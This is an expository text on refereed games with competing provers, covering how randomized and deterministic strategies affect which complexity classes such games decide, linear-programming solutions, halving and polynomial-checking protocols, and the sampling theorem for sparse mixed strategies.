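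The referee must also raise the 1/2 for true claims. It has only one round, so it plays m copies of the game at once. It draws m pairs of questions, picks one from each pair, and sends the yes-prover the m chosen questions along with its choices. The no-prover sees all 2m questions but not the choices. It must report how the yes-prover would have answered under each of the 2ᵐ possible choices, because a dishonest yes-prover might change its answer to one question depending on which others it received.

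The referee accepts if the no-prover misreports the choice that was actually made. It also accepts if, in some copy of the game, the answers reported for that choice and for another choice with the opposite question would together pass the original check.

With two copies there are four possible choices. If the claim is true, the no-prover can win only by reporting truthfully on the actual choice and lying about the other three, since one more truthful report would complete a pair of answers that passes. It doesn't know which choice is the actual one, so it wins with probability at most 1/4. If the claim is false, the no-prover tells the truth about all four choices. For each of the two copies, two choices use the opposite question, so there are four chances for a pair of answers to pass by luck, each with probability at most ε. With ε at 1/100, the referee accepts a false claim with probability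 at most 4/100.

For general m, the error is at most 2⁻ᵐ on true claims and m2ᵐ⁻¹ε on false ones. To make both bounds small, first choose a large enough m, then an original proof with a small enough ε for that m. The length of the answers grows exponentially with m.

### What the deterministic game can decide

Kiwi and colleagues first limit the referee to a number of coin flips that grows like the logarithm of the input length n, and the provers to answers of constant length. The coin flips then have only polynomially many outcomes, so the referee can ask only polynomially many different questions. Under these limits, the deterministic game decides exactly the problems in NP, for any constant error below 1/2.

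The construction above shows that this proof system can decide every problem in NP. Conversely, every problem it can decide is in NP. A yes-prover's strategy is a list of short answers, one for each of polynomially many questions, so an NP machine can guess the whole list, work out the no-prover's best reply to each question, and compute the probability of acceptance.

The no-prover does not make the game harder to decide, because its best reply to a known strategy is easy to compute. The paper's main theorem generalizes this to longer sequences of provers that alternate between the yes-side and the no-side, where each knows the strategies of those before it. With k + 1 provers, such games decide exactly the kth level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of classes that begins with NP, and the last prover never adds a level. The second level, for example, contains questions of the form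 "is there a choice that works against every possible counter-choice?"

The referee also has to tolerate some error on true claims. Kiwi and colleagues remark, without printing the proof, that a game that always accepts true claims can decide only easier problems. With two provers, if the referee must always accept a true claim, an honest answer to a question must lead to acceptance whatever the no-prover replies and however the referee's coins could have fallen. The answer to one question then has no bearing on the answer to another, so a fast machine can find a good answer to each separately. Such a game decides only problems in P, the class that machines can solve in polynomial time.

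### Why coins reduce NP to P

If both provers may randomize, the same one-round game decides only the problems in P. Kiwi and colleagues prove this by writing the game as a *linear program*, the problem of maximizing a weighted sum of unknowns that must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time.

They first observe that a mixed strategy contains far more detail than the game uses. A 100-vertex graph has 3¹⁰⁰ colourings, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, and a mixed strategy could give each its own probability. But the yes-prover answers only one question, so the only part of its strategy that matters is the probability x(q, a) that it gives answer a to question q. For the colouring game, that is 300 numbers. These numbers don't record how its answers to different vertices are related. This referee therefore cannot distinguish a yes-prover that holds a valid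 colouring of the triangle and randomly shuffles the colour names from one that picks a random colour for whichever vertex it is asked about.

Write y(q′, b) for the probability that the no-prover gives answer b to question q′. Let π(r) be the probability that the referee's coins fall as r, let q(r) and q′(r) be the questions it then sends, and let V(r, a, b) be 1 if it accepts the answers a and b and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of acceptance is

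Σᵣ π(r) Σₐ,ᵦ V(r, a, b) · x(q(r), a) · y(q′(r), b), where β runs over the no-prover's answers b.

For a fixed x, the no-prover can minimize this sum one question at a time. Let c(q′, b) be the part of the sum that comes from question q′ if the no-prover always answers it with b. The no-prover chooses the b with the smallest c(q′, b). To express that choice linearly, we introduce a number t(q′) for each question, require that t(q′) ≤ c(q′, b) for every b, and maximize the sum of the t(q′). At the maximum, each t(q′) equals the smallest c(q′, b). Since every c(q′, b) is linear in the x's, a single linear program can choose the x's and the t(q′) together, which gives the yes-prover's best strategy and the value of the game.

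The program for the colouring game has three unknowns for each vertex and one for each edge, so 18 for the complete graph on four vertices. If every x(v, a) must be 0 or 1, as for a deterministic yes-prover, solving the program means finding a colouring with the fewest bad edges, which is NP-hard. If fractions are allowed, the problem is in P, and setting every x(v, a) to 1/3 is optimal on every graph.

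A polynomial-time machine can solve the resulting program and decide the claim without any provers, whatever questions the referee asks. So if P and NP differ, as nearly everyone expects, changing the colouring game's questions will not let a referee with so few coins and such short answers check all NP claims when the yes-prover can toss coins.

Only the yes-prover's coins matter here, since a no-prover that knows x always has a pure best response.

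### When knowing the opponent's strategy stops mattering

Linear programs come in pairs, and by the strong duality theorem both programs in a pair have the same optimum. Here the partner program finds the no-prover's best strategy if the no-prover commits first. Duality therefore shows, as the minimax theorem does, that the order of commitment doesn't matter. In the colouring game, the no-prover secures its 1/3 by reporting a random colour twice, without having read anything. A prover who would have played well anyway gains nothing from learning only the optimal probabilities its opponent uses.

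*On Quantum Versions of the Yao Principle* applies the same theorem to a game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks an input. On its worst-case input, the best randomized algorithm succeeds exactly as often as the best deterministic algorithm does against the hardest probability distribution over inputs.

A prover that knows its opponent's odds may still not know its draw. *The Entangled Quantum Polynomial Hierarchy Collapses* (2024) describes a longer arrangement in which provers take turns announcing probability distributions, and nobody draws from any of them until all have been announced. Each prover knows the odds of those before it but still has to prepare for every draw. In the deterministic game of Kiwi and colleagues, every probability is 0 or 1, so knowing the odds means knowing the draw. A debater trained against one fixed opponent would be in much the same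 position as their no-prover, and would lose its advantage if the opponent began to randomize.

Provers on the same side gain nothing from mixing, even if they toss their coins together in advance, because some pure strategy in the mixture does at least as well as the mixture. The same is true of a best response to a known strategy. *Quantum Coloring Games on Complete Graphs* (2026) makes this point about players who cooperate to colour a complete graph without seeing each other's vertices. Mixing can help when an opponent can adapt. A triangle has six perfect colourings, and each earns the yes-prover 1/2 against a no-prover that knows it. Drawing one of the six at random earns 2/3, because the no-prover must then use a single reply to all six.

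### Longer questions and answers

Kiwi and colleagues also let the referee toss polynomially many coins and the provers send answers of polynomial length. With a deterministic yes-prover, the game then decides exactly the problems in NEXP. The error on true claims is one over a polynomial, rather than an arbitrarily small constant, and the error on false claims is exponentially small. The no-prover's report still lists 2ᵐ cases, so m can grow only logarithmically to keep the report polynomially long.

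In the smaller game, the yes-prover's strategy is a short list that anyone could give the referee to read in full. In the larger game, the list is exponentially long, so the referee could never read it, but a no-prover that knows the list can quote the one entry the referee needs.

When the provers may randomize, the linear program still works, but it is exponentially large, so solving it takes exponential time. This gives an upper bound of EXP for the one-round game. Kiwi and colleagues note that Feigenbaum and colleagues obtained this bound independently. Feigenbaum reports that Feige and Kilian later showed that one-round games with a gap between 2/3 and 1/3 decide exactly the languages in PSPACE. Reaching all of EXP takes polynomially many rounds, and *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* credits Koller and Megiddo with the proof that games of that length decide only languages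 in EXP.

| One-round game | Few coins, constant-length answers | Polynomially many coins, polynomial-length answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two provers on the same side | NP | NEXP |
| Opposed provers, yes-prover deterministic and known to the no-prover | NP | NEXP |
| Opposed provers, both may randomize | P | PSPACE |

Gutoski (2010), in *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers*, explains how to solve an exponentially large problem with polynomial memory. Because of the gap, a machine only has to approximate the value. It can start from some table of answer probabilities and repeatedly shift weight toward the answers that do better. Many processors working in parallel could do this very quickly, and by a known theorem, a fast parallel calculation on an exponentially large but compactly described input can be done with polynomial memory. Gutoski describes the original proof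 by Feige and Kilian as a complicated precursor of this method.

The problem gets harder again without the gap. *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* deals with games whose payoff table is exponentially large but comes from a small circuit, so a referee could compute any single entry quickly. Computing the exact value of such a game is at least as hard as every problem in EXP, but a randomized polynomial-time machine with access to answers to NP questions can approximate the value to within a fixed margin.

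### Coins on the liar's side

In the toy games where randomizing rescued the honest prover, the claim was true but a fixed plan was too easy to anticipate. Mixing also helps the honest yes-prover in the colouring game, raising its guarantee on the triangle from 1/2 to 2/3. But it helps the dishonest yes-prover more, because that prover has more to hide. On the complete graph with four vertices, mixing raises the dishonest yes-prover's guarantee from 5/12 to the same 2/3.

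A little randomness is enough to undermine the proof. Suppose the liar on four vertices fixes its best colouring but, with probability δ, replaces its answer with a random colour. Against a no-prover that knows this strategy, the referee accepts with probability 5/12 + δ/4. At δ = 1/3 this is 1/2, the same as for an honest prover with a fixed colouring on the triangle.

The referee cannot tell whether a prover is randomizing, because a single answer looks the same whether it comes from a fixed table or a coin flip. Kiwi and colleagues ban randomness by definition, so their results depend on a rule that nothing in the game enforces. If a prover might randomize, a guarantee that assumes it doesn't could fail just when that prover is lying. This partly explains why Feigenbaum considers mixed strategies essential to a theory of refereed games.

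A referee can also hold a prover to one story by questioning two provers on the same side who cannot talk to each other. In the colouring game, it could sometimes ask both about the same vertex and sometimes about the two ends of an edge. Two yes-provers who picked colours independently at random would disagree about the same vertex two times in three. They could instead agree on a random colouring in advance, but then each colouring they might draw has to pass the referee's checks by itself, and every three-colouring of the complete graph with four vertices gives some edge the same colour at both ends.

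Opposed teams of this kind restore much of the power lost when each side has a single randomizing prover. Gutoski reports a result of Feigenbaum and colleagues that games between two such teams, both free to randomize, can decide every problem that an exponential-time machine could solve with access to answers to NP questions, a class that contains NEXP.

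## Checking an exponentially long computation

A referee who asks private questions over many rounds can still decide every problem in EXP with only one prover on each side, even if both provers toss coins. But the full record of an exponentially long computation is far too long to send. If we write the machine's memory after each step as one row, a run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps can fill 2¹⁰⁰ rows of up to 2¹⁰⁰ cells each, and the referee has time to look at only a few thousand cells.

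Such a table is easy to check locally. The machine changes its memory in one place at a time, so each cell depends on only a few cells in the row above. A table that starts from the right input and ends with the wrong answer must therefore contain at least one cell that does not follow from those above it, but finding that cell is difficult.

### An inspection game

Suppose a liar hides one false cell among N, and a challenger inspects k of them without knowing where it is. If the challenger always inspects the same k cells and the liar knows which, the liar puts the false cell somewhere else and is never caught. If the challenger picks the k cells uniformly at random, it catches the liar with probability k/N, wherever the false cell is. It cannot guarantee more, because a liar who hides the cell uniformly at random is caught with probability k/N whichever k cells the challenger inspects.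 The value of the game is therefore k/N, while the challenger's pure maximin is 0.

When N is astronomically large, k/N is close to 0, so randomizing alone helps very little. Requiring the liar to write the table in a redundant code, in which any false claim makes at least a quarter of the cells wrong, fixes this. Ten independent, uniformly random looks then all miss with probability at most 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.06, so the challenger catches the liar with probability at least 0.94, however long the table is. Ten fixed looks would still miss every wrong cell if the liar could choose which quarter to corrupt.

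Feigenbaum describes debates that use this idea, which she developed with Condon, Lund and Shor. Two provers argue in the open for polynomially many moves, which they write in a suitable code. The referee tosses O(log n) coins and reads only a constant number of bits of the transcript. It always accepts true claims and rejects false ones with probability at least 2/3. Debates of this kind decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Only the referee randomizes. Each prover has a good pure strategy because both see every move and the referee chooses which bits to read after they have finished.

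But that transcript has polynomial length, so no prover can write out an exponentially long table in it. A prover can only answer questions about individual cells, and a lying prover could invent each cell when asked, so the referee needs the other prover's help.

### Finding a lie by halving

An honest prover can compute the whole table, so it knows which of its opponent's claims are false. *Refereed Learning* gives a simple protocol that uses this knowledge to check the sum of 2ᵈ numbers when the referee can look up any one of them. One prover states the total and the totals of the two halves. The referee checks that the halves add up and asks the other prover which half is wrong. The first prover then splits that half, and the process repeats. After d rounds a single number is left, and the referee looks it up.

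Suppose the numbers are 3, 1, 4 and 2, which add up to 10, and a liar claims the total is 12, with halves of 4 and 8. The honest opponent points to the second half, whose real total is 6. The liar has to split 8 into two numbers, say 4 and 4, and the opponent points to the last one. The referee looks it up and finds 2, not 4. A false total always has at least one false half, so an honest opponent can always lead the referee to a false number. If the prover's total is true and it splits truthfully, every accusation leads to a correct number. The referee then swaps the provers' roles to test the other's total. It always gets the right sum using two lookups, and neither the referee nor the provers flip coins.

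The same method works for a long computation that uses little memory. One prover states what the memory held halfway through the run, and the other says which half contains the mistake. After 100 rounds, a dispute about 2¹⁰⁰ steps has narrowed to one step.

If the memory is also exponentially large, the prover cannot send all of it at the halfway point. It could instead send a single cell and the few cells above it that determine its value. The opponent would then point to a false one among these, and the provers could continue up the table row by row. With 2¹⁰⁰ rows, however, that would take up to 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. Such an obstacle is expected, because games in which both provers see everything cannot get beyond PSPACE.

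### Comparing answers at hidden points

In *Making Games Short* (1997), Feige and Kilian overcame the obstacle by using private questions. Kol and Raz combined Feige and Kilian's one-round protocol with a single-prover protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, and their version is the easiest to follow.

The protocol represents the computation as a circuit with s gates in d layers, with the output at the top and the input at the bottom. It encodes each layer as a low-degree polynomial, modulo a prime, that equals the gates' values at certain points and is also defined at many others. This encoding serves the same purpose as the redundant code in the inspection game, because two different low-degree polynomials disagree at nearly every point.

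For example, suppose that a prover should send the polynomial 2r + 1, modulo 101, and that the referee knows the correct value at one point, r = 5. A lying prover who knows which point the referee will check can send 2r + 1 + 3(r − 5), which always passes because it is right at r = 5, though it is wrong everywhere else. If the referee picks the point uniformly at random and keeps it secret, any wrong straight line passes with probability at most 1/101.

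The protocol chains many such checks together:

1. The referee draws random points and random lines and curves through them. It sends the curves to the yes-prover, and the lines and some of the points to the no-prover.
2. Each prover replies with polynomials that describe the circuit along the lines or curves it received.
3. The referee starts at the input layer, where it can work out one value of the layer's polynomial itself. It compares that value with the yes-prover's reply at a point that the yes-prover cannot identify.
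4. If the two agree, the reply is almost certainly correct along the whole curve. The referee uses it to compute a correct value for the next comparison, which tests a reply from the no-prover.
5. It continues in this way, alternating between the provers, until it reaches the output.

Moving up one layer takes many comparisons, because each value in a layer is a long sum over pairs of gates in the layer below, and the referee must eliminate the sum's variables one at a time. If the two values in any comparison differ, the prover whose reply the referee is testing has answered wrongly, because the other value is correct.

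The protocol depends on neither prover knowing where the referee will test its replies. Kol and Raz prove that the questions each prover receives are statistically independent of the points at which the referee will compare that prover's answers. The referee therefore misses a wrong polynomial with probability at most about 1/(2 log s), or about one in 200 for a circuit with 2¹⁰⁰ gates. This error doesn't add up over the thousands of comparisons, because if the referee catches the first wrong polynomial, it knows who lied and stops, so it errs only if it misses that one.

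The protocol uses one round and d times a power of log s bits. With r rounds, the factor d shrinks to its r-th root, as one would expect from a search that splits the disputed layers into that many stretches in each round and keeps one. For a computation with 2¹⁰⁰ layers, the factor is 2¹⁰⁰ in one round, 1,024 in ten rounds and 2 in a hundred.

This is why the number of rounds matters. Compactly described circuits with exponentially many gates but only polynomially many layers decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and one round is enough for these. An arbitrary problem in EXP may need exponentially many layers, but log s and log d are still polynomial in n, so polynomially many rounds keep the conversation to polynomial length. With any constant number of rounds, a conversation of polynomial length can handle only polynomially many layers. *Class Description*, an entry in an online catalogue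 of complexity classes, lists as unknown whether games with a constant number of turns decide exactly PSPACE.

### Computing the value in exponential time

Such games also cannot decide any problem outside EXP, because a machine can compute the value of any of them in exponential time. In the 1995 framework of Feigenbaum and colleagues, the referee's coin tosses become chance moves, which gives a game tree with paths of polynomial length and exponentially many positions.

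Searching through all mixed strategies is infeasible. Suppose the referee sends a prover one of two questions in each of ten rounds, and the prover answers yes or no each time. A prover that remembers everything can face 699,050 different situations, so it has 2⁶⁹⁹⁰⁵⁰ pure strategies, and a mixed strategy can assign a probability to each.

By Kuhn's theorem, the prover can do as well with a behaviour strategy as with a mixed one. Here a behaviour strategy consists of 699,050 probabilities, one for each situation. The chance of any complete line of play is then a product of ten of these probabilities, and a linear program cannot contain products of its variables.

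Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel avoid this by using as unknowns the numbers r(a) from the proof of Kuhn's theorem. Each r(a) is the probability that the prover's strategy makes move a and all of its own earlier moves leading up to it. These numbers have to satisfy only linear conditions. At each information set, the values r(a) of the available moves are nonnegative and add up to the value of the prover's previous move, or to 1 if it hasn't moved yet. The probability of a complete line of play is then the product of the probability of the chance moves and one r from each prover.

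Now fix the yes-prover's r. If the no-prover has perfect recall, its information sets form trees, so it can find its best reply by working backward through them. Let c(I, b) be the part of the acceptance probability that comes from lines of play in which b, made at information set I, is the no-prover's last move. This is linear in the yes-prover's r. We then introduce an unknown t(I) for each information set of the no-prover and require, for every move b available there,

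t(I) ≤ c(I, b) + Σ t(I′),

where I′ runs over the information sets the no-prover may reach next after playing b at I. Maximizing the sum of t(I) over all the places where the no-prover may make its first move gives the value of the game, and the r's at the maximum give the yes-prover an optimal strategy. (If some lines of play give the no-prover no move at all, we add their share of the acceptance probability to the sum.) With a single round this reduces to the program that Kiwi and colleagues used.

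In the ten-round example, the program has about 1.4 million unknowns for the yes-prover instead of 2⁶⁹⁹'⁰⁵⁰. In general, the program is about as large as the game tree, so a machine can solve it in exponential time when the tree has exponential size.

This bound holds with or without a gap. Feigenbaum and colleagues proved that games without a gap reach all of EXP, and left open whether games with a gap do too. Feige and Kilian proved that they do with polynomially many rounds, but their one-round games reach only PSPACE. Feigenbaum concludes that the importance of the gap seems to depend on the number of rounds.

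### When neither side has a winning plan

If refereed games were defined with pure strategies only, many games would have no verdict. The definition would require the yes-prover to have a fixed plan that beats every opponent when the claim is true, and the no-prover to have one when the claim is false. In the inspection game with the redundant code, neither has such a plan. A challenger who checks a fixed list of cells catches nothing if the liar knows the list, and a liar with a fixed set of wrong cells is certain to lose to a challenger who knows the set. A challenger who picks cells at random, however, wins 94 percent of the time.

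Matching pennies, in which the referee compares two hidden bits, is the extreme case, with a pure maximin of 0 and a pure minimax of 1. If a referee's game on some input is equivalent to this one, a pure-strategy definition leaves that input undecided. If provers may mix, every game has a value (here 1/2), so in the model without a gap every referee decides some language. With a gap, inputs whose game has a value between 1/3 and 2/3 are still undecided, so the game's designer has to avoid those values.

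Pure strategies are also harder to compute. In *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025) determined how hard it is to decide whether a player can guarantee a given payoff with one pure strategy. They study such strategies partly because people find them easier to predict and verify, and because a defender who rarely changes its security policy may look deterministic to an attacker anyway. The table shows some of their results for games whose whole tree is part of the input.

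| Player with the pure strategy | Opponent | No chance moves | Chance moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| sees everything | sees everything | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| sees everything | perfect recall, but doesn't see everything | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| perfect recall, but doesn't see everything | perfect recall, but doesn't see everything | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| perfect recall, but doesn't see everything | imperfect recall | polynomial time | complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |

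If both players have perfect recall and may randomize, the linear program finds the best guarantee in polynomial time, with or without chance moves. Allowing randomized strategies therefore makes the game easier to solve. Li and colleagues also show that the hard cases remain hard even if every game ends in a win or loss.

The column without chance moves rests on an observation by Hansen and others. If one player follows a known pure strategy and nobody tosses coins, every reply by the opponent leads to one line of play. The opponent can plan that line in advance and follow it without seeing any moves, so it does as well as if it could see them all.

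This gives a quick way to compute the pure maximin by working backward from the end of the game. At each of its information sets, the player finds the worst result of each available move over all the positions the player might be in, then picks the move whose worst result is best. In the earlier game with arguments A and B, this rule picks B.

This fails when there are hidden chance moves, because a known plan no longer leads to a single line of play and what the opponent can see starts to matter. The question is still in NP if the opponent has perfect recall, since a machine can guess the plan and compute the opponent's best reply in linear time. If the opponent can forget, even finding its best reply to a known plan is hard, so the problem moves up a level in the polynomial hierarchy.

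On a tree of exponential size, the guessed plan is exponentially long and checking it takes exponential time, so the same argument puts the pure maximin in NEXP, while the value is in EXP. Kiwi and colleagues' deterministic games reach all of NEXP because the no-prover may read the yes-prover's plan even when the claim is false. If whichever prover is honest must have a pure strategy that wins against every opposing strategy, the game also satisfies the ordinary definition, since a pure strategy is a special case of a mixed one. Such games therefore cannot decide anything outside EXP.

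### Who tosses the coins

The challenger in the inspection game needs to randomize, but the referee can be the challenger, as in Kol and Raz's protocol. The referee randomly draws the points, lines and curves, and the question alone determines the honest prover's reply, which is the true polynomial. The opponent may know this rule perfectly and still not know where the referee will compare the answers.

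*Refereed Learning* also has the referee flip the coins, even when the task is to draw a random sample from a probability distribution over exponentially many items. The provers put the items in a fixed order, and the referee announces a random number p between 0 and 1. The honest prover returns the item at which the running total of the probabilities passes p. If three items have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and p is 0.6, it returns the second one, where the total goes from 0.2 to 0.7. The referee confirms these totals with the halving protocol. p doesn't have to be secret, because only one item is correct and the referee can check which.

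The definitions in both works let the honest prover randomize, but it does not need to in these protocols. A dishonest prover may also randomize, but doing so does not help it.

In any game where the referee has a private channel to each prover, the referee can also supply the provers' randomness by first sending each one a secret random string. A prover can then use its string instead of tossing coins and follow a fixed rule. In the game with arguments A and B, the referee could privately send the yes-prover a random number from 1 to 10. The rule "play A on 1 to 4 and B otherwise" is a pure strategy in the enlarged game, and it wins with probability 0.7 against every opponent. Without the number, no pure strategy could guarantee more than 0.5. If the opponent sees the number, the guarantee falls back to 0.5.

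The string also has to be short enough to send. Polynomially many bits are enough for a guarantee slightly below the value, and a game with a gap can tolerate that loss. In the model without a gap, even a tiny loss could change the answer from yes to no.

So letting the provers randomize does not enlarge the class of problems that games with a gap can decide, as long as the referee has private coins and private channels. The provers' coins make up for coins the referee has not supplied. An honest prover can give the right answer if it knows its reply will face a random, hidden check, but without such a check it must randomize when its opponent can prepare for its exact answer.

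### A random player in place of a prover

In games with perfect information, a player who moves at random can replace one of the provers. Feigenbaum recounts that Papadimitriou replaced the no-prover with a player who tosses fair coins for every move, and found that these "games against nature" still decide exactly PSPACE. Lund and others, and Shamir, proved the same for the version with a gap, known as Arthur-Merlin games. In 1998 Feigenbaum listed as open whether a random player can also replace a prover in games with imperfect information.

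If the random player picks its moves uniformly, regardless of what it has seen, the referee can toss the same coins itself. That leaves one prover facing a referee with private coins. If the prover has perfect recall, we can evaluate the game in polynomial memory with the tree that Feige and colleagues used for broadcast networks, leaving out the other prover's levels. These games therefore decide only languages in PSPACE, and Arthur-Merlin games already decide all of those languages. So replacing either of two perfect-recall provers with a random player shrinks the class from EXP to PSPACE, unless EXP = PSPACE.

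If a liar in the halving protocol keeps its false claim in one half at every step, an opponent that picks halves by coin toss follows that claim through 100 rounds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An honest prover always follows it. In the inspection game, however, picking cells at random is the challenger's best strategy, so a random player does just as well.

The result is different when a prover is forgetful. Li and colleagues, who exclude players that forget whether they have already made a decision, treat a player with imperfect recall as a team whose members each remember everything but cannot talk to one another. Two cooperating provers who cannot talk to each other can convince a referee with private coins of any true claim in NEXP. Feigenbaum and colleagues obtained the same class with a forgetful yes-prover and a strategic no-prover, so the games still decide exactly NEXP if a random player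 replaces the no-prover. If a random player replaces the forgetful yes-prover instead, only a no-prover with perfect recall is left, and the class falls to PSPACE.

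## How many random bits a prover needs

A referee can supply a prover's randomness only if the random string is short enough to send. The number of random bits needed is easiest to work out for a one-turn game, in which each prover submits one document without seeing the other's and the referee then decides.

If a document has 100 bits, each prover can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ documents, and the game is a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows and 2¹⁰⁰ columns. The referee's program can compute any single entry quickly, so this is a *succinct zero-sum game*.

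### One fixed document or a random one

Suppose the referee tosses no coins, so every entry is 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). We could require the honest prover to win with one fixed document. Some yes-document must then beat every no-document if the claim is true, and some no-document must beat every yes-document if it is false. The problems that a referee can decide under this rule form the class S2P, introduced in the 1990s by Canetti and by Russell and Sundaram.

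The two provers can't both have such a document, because the table entry where the two documents meet would have to be both 1 and 0. Sometimes neither has one, as in the exclusive-or game. A referee fails the definition if this happens for even one claim.

The usual definition of a refereed game lets the provers draw their documents at random. Ghosh and Watrous (2020), in *Complexity limitations on one-turn quantum refereed games*, explain that the resulting class is S2P whether or not the provers may do this, even if the referee also tosses coins. This follows from a theorem that a good mixture needs only a few documents.

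### The sampling theorem

Ingo Althöfer, in *On sparse approximations to randomized strategies and convex combinations* (1994), and Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, proved the theorem independently. Let v be the value of the game and let c be the number of documents the no-prover can choose from. For any ε > 0 and any whole number k greater than

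ln c / (2ε²),

there is a list of k yes-documents, possibly with repeats, such that a yes-prover who picks one of them uniformly at random wins with probability greater than v − ε against every no-document. The same holds for the no-prover with the roles exchanged.

To prove it, draw k documents independently from an optimal mixed strategy for the yes-prover. Each one wins against a fixed no-document with some probability between 0 and 1, and the expected value of that probability is at least v because the mixed strategy is optimal. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of these probabilities over the k documents is at most v − ε with probability at most e^(−2kε²), which is less than 1/c when k is above the bound.

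There are c no-documents, so the expected number that hold the list to v − ε or below is less than 1. Some list must therefore have fewer than one such document, which means it has none. The no-prover's best reply to a known mixture can be a single document, so this list guarantees more than v − ε against any strategy.

With c = 2¹⁰⁰ and ε = 0.1, the bound is 69.31 / 0.02, so 3,466 documents are enough. Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 outcomes, so a prover with a list of 4,096 documents needs 12 random bits per game.

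| Length of the opponent's document | Loss of at most 0.1 | Loss of at most 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 3,466 documents, 12 random bits | 346,574 documents, 19 random bits |
| 1,000,000 bits | about 35 million documents, 26 random bits | about 3.5 billion documents, 32 random bits |

The prover needs one more random bit if the opponent's document doubles in length, and two more if the permitted loss is halved. The length of the prover's own document doesn't appear in the formula.

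The guarantee holds even if the opponent has read the entire list. Only the 12 bits have to stay secret, and the prover has to draw new ones for every game, because an opponent who knows them faces a pure strategy.

### Turning the coins into a longer document

The proof that the two rules give the same class relies on a list of this length being short enough to submit. In *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games*, Fortnow, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Umans replace the original game with one in which each prover submits a list of documents. The new referee tries every document on the yes-prover's list against every document on the no-prover's list, and accepts if the yes-prover wins more than half of the pairings.

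If the claim is true, the value is at least 2/3, so a list with a loss of at most 1/6 wins more than half its games against every no-document, and therefore against any list of them. For 100-bit documents, 1,248 entries are enough, and the referee checks about 1.6 million pairs. If the claim is false, the no-prover has a list that works the same way. The honest prover can therefore submit its list as one fixed document and win with certainty, and neither the provers nor the referee needs random bits.

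The referee has to average over the pairs. Lipton and Young also prove a version of their theorem for a player who may try several pure strategies and keep the best. In a game with value 2/3 and 100-bit documents, a list of 64 yes-documents can include, for every no-document, at least one that beats it. But a dishonest yes-prover in a game with value 1/3 can do the same with 171 documents, so a referee that accepted whenever some document on the list won would also accept false claims.

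Randomization made a large difference in the one-round game of Kiwi and colleagues because their rules required even a lying yes-prover to follow a fixed plan. In S2P, only the honest prover has to win with a fixed document, and a lying prover may already use any strategy.

### Why the list is hard to find

The proof shows that a good list exists by drawing one from an optimal mixture, but that mixture may assign a probability to each of 2¹⁰⁰ documents. A prover that already had the mixture could play it directly. Trying every list is infeasible, because there are 2³⁴⁶⁶⁰⁰ lists of 3,466 documents with 100 bits each. Checking even one list means ruling out all 2¹⁰⁰ replies to it.

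If someone writes out the whole table, the task is manageable. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm for it, and Kalyanaraman and Umans (2007), in *Algorithms for Playing Games with Limited Randomness*, give another that also works for games that are not zero-sum. For tables that only a program can describe, *On the complexity of succinct zero-sum games* contains an algorithm that is allowed to toss coins and to ask NP questions, meaning questions of the form "is there a document with this easily checked property?". It adapts a learning method by Freund and Schapire:

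1. Start with a no-prover that picks uniformly among all its documents.
2. Find a yes-document that does nearly as well as possible against the no-prover's current mixture.
3. Reduce the weight of every no-document that loses to it by a fixed factor.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The yes-documents found along the way form the list.

Over the rounds, the no-prover's mixture shifts toward documents that beat the earlier replies, so later yes-documents have to do well against those documents. For 2¹⁰⁰ documents and a loss of 0.1, Freund and Schapire's formula calls for about 62,400 rounds, and each round cuts the weight of a losing document by about 4.5 percent. Approximating the best replies adds some more rounds. Choosing from a list of that length takes 16 random bits instead of 12.

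The 2¹⁰⁰ weights depend only on the yes-documents found so far, so the algorithm stores those documents instead of the weights and uses NP queries to draw no-documents with the right probabilities. To find a good reply, it draws a sample of no-documents and checks whether some yes-document beats at least a given number of them. At the end it builds lists for both provers and checks whether any document does too well against either list. If one does, it reports failure, so it may occasionally fail but never returns a bad list.

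Fortnow and his co-authors also prove that estimating the value to within a fixed margin is as hard as any problem in S2P. Every S2P problem is a game whose value is 1 or 0, so anyone who can estimate values to within 1/4 can solve it. Conversely, the game with submitted lists shows that an S2P referee can tell a value clearly above some threshold from one clearly below it. (Strictly, this concerns the version of S2P in which someone promises that the value isn't close to the threshold.)

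They don't know how to remove the randomness from this method. A deterministic method that uses an NP oracle would imply that some problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle have no polynomial-size circuits, and they take this as a sign that such a method will be hard to find. A real debater, unlike a prover with unlimited computing power, would have to search for its list.

### How short the list can be

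The sampling theorem is a general bound, and many games need far fewer documents. Kalyanaraman and Umans show that if one player has only m pure strategies, the other can play optimally by mixing at most m of its own. A prover facing eight possible objections therefore needs to mix at most eight arguments.

The structure of the referee's rule can also reduce the number of random bits a prover needs. Suppose a referee scores each argument on five qualities and accepts with a probability equal to a weighted sum of the scores, where the weights depend on the opponent's document. A mixture of arguments then affects the outcome only through its five average scores, and some mixture of at most six arguments has exactly the same averages. Kalyanaraman and Umans describe such games as having small rank.

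In other games, the logarithm in the theorem is unavoidable. Suppose the yes-prover names one of 104 witnesses, the no-prover names 52 to discredit, and the yes-prover wins if its witness is not among them. The no-prover has about 2¹⁰⁰ pure strategies. If the yes-prover picks uniformly among all 104 witnesses, it wins half the time, which is the value of the game. If it picks from only 52 witnesses or fewer, the no-prover can discredit them all. To guarantee a win probability of 0.4, it must pick from at least 87, because the no-prover will discredit the 52 likeliest. This takes 7 random bits. Kalyanaraman and Umans note that, in general, the support of a near-optimal strategy can't be smaller than about the logarithm of the number of pure strategies.

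*Commitment to Sparse Strategies in Two-Player Games* (Afiouni, Černý and colleagues, 2024) studies lists of fewer than ten strategies, for which the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Short lists matter for players such as security patrols, who can't carry out a plan with hundreds of variants. In experiments on random games and games modeled on security problems, well-chosen small supports often reached more than 90 percent of the value.

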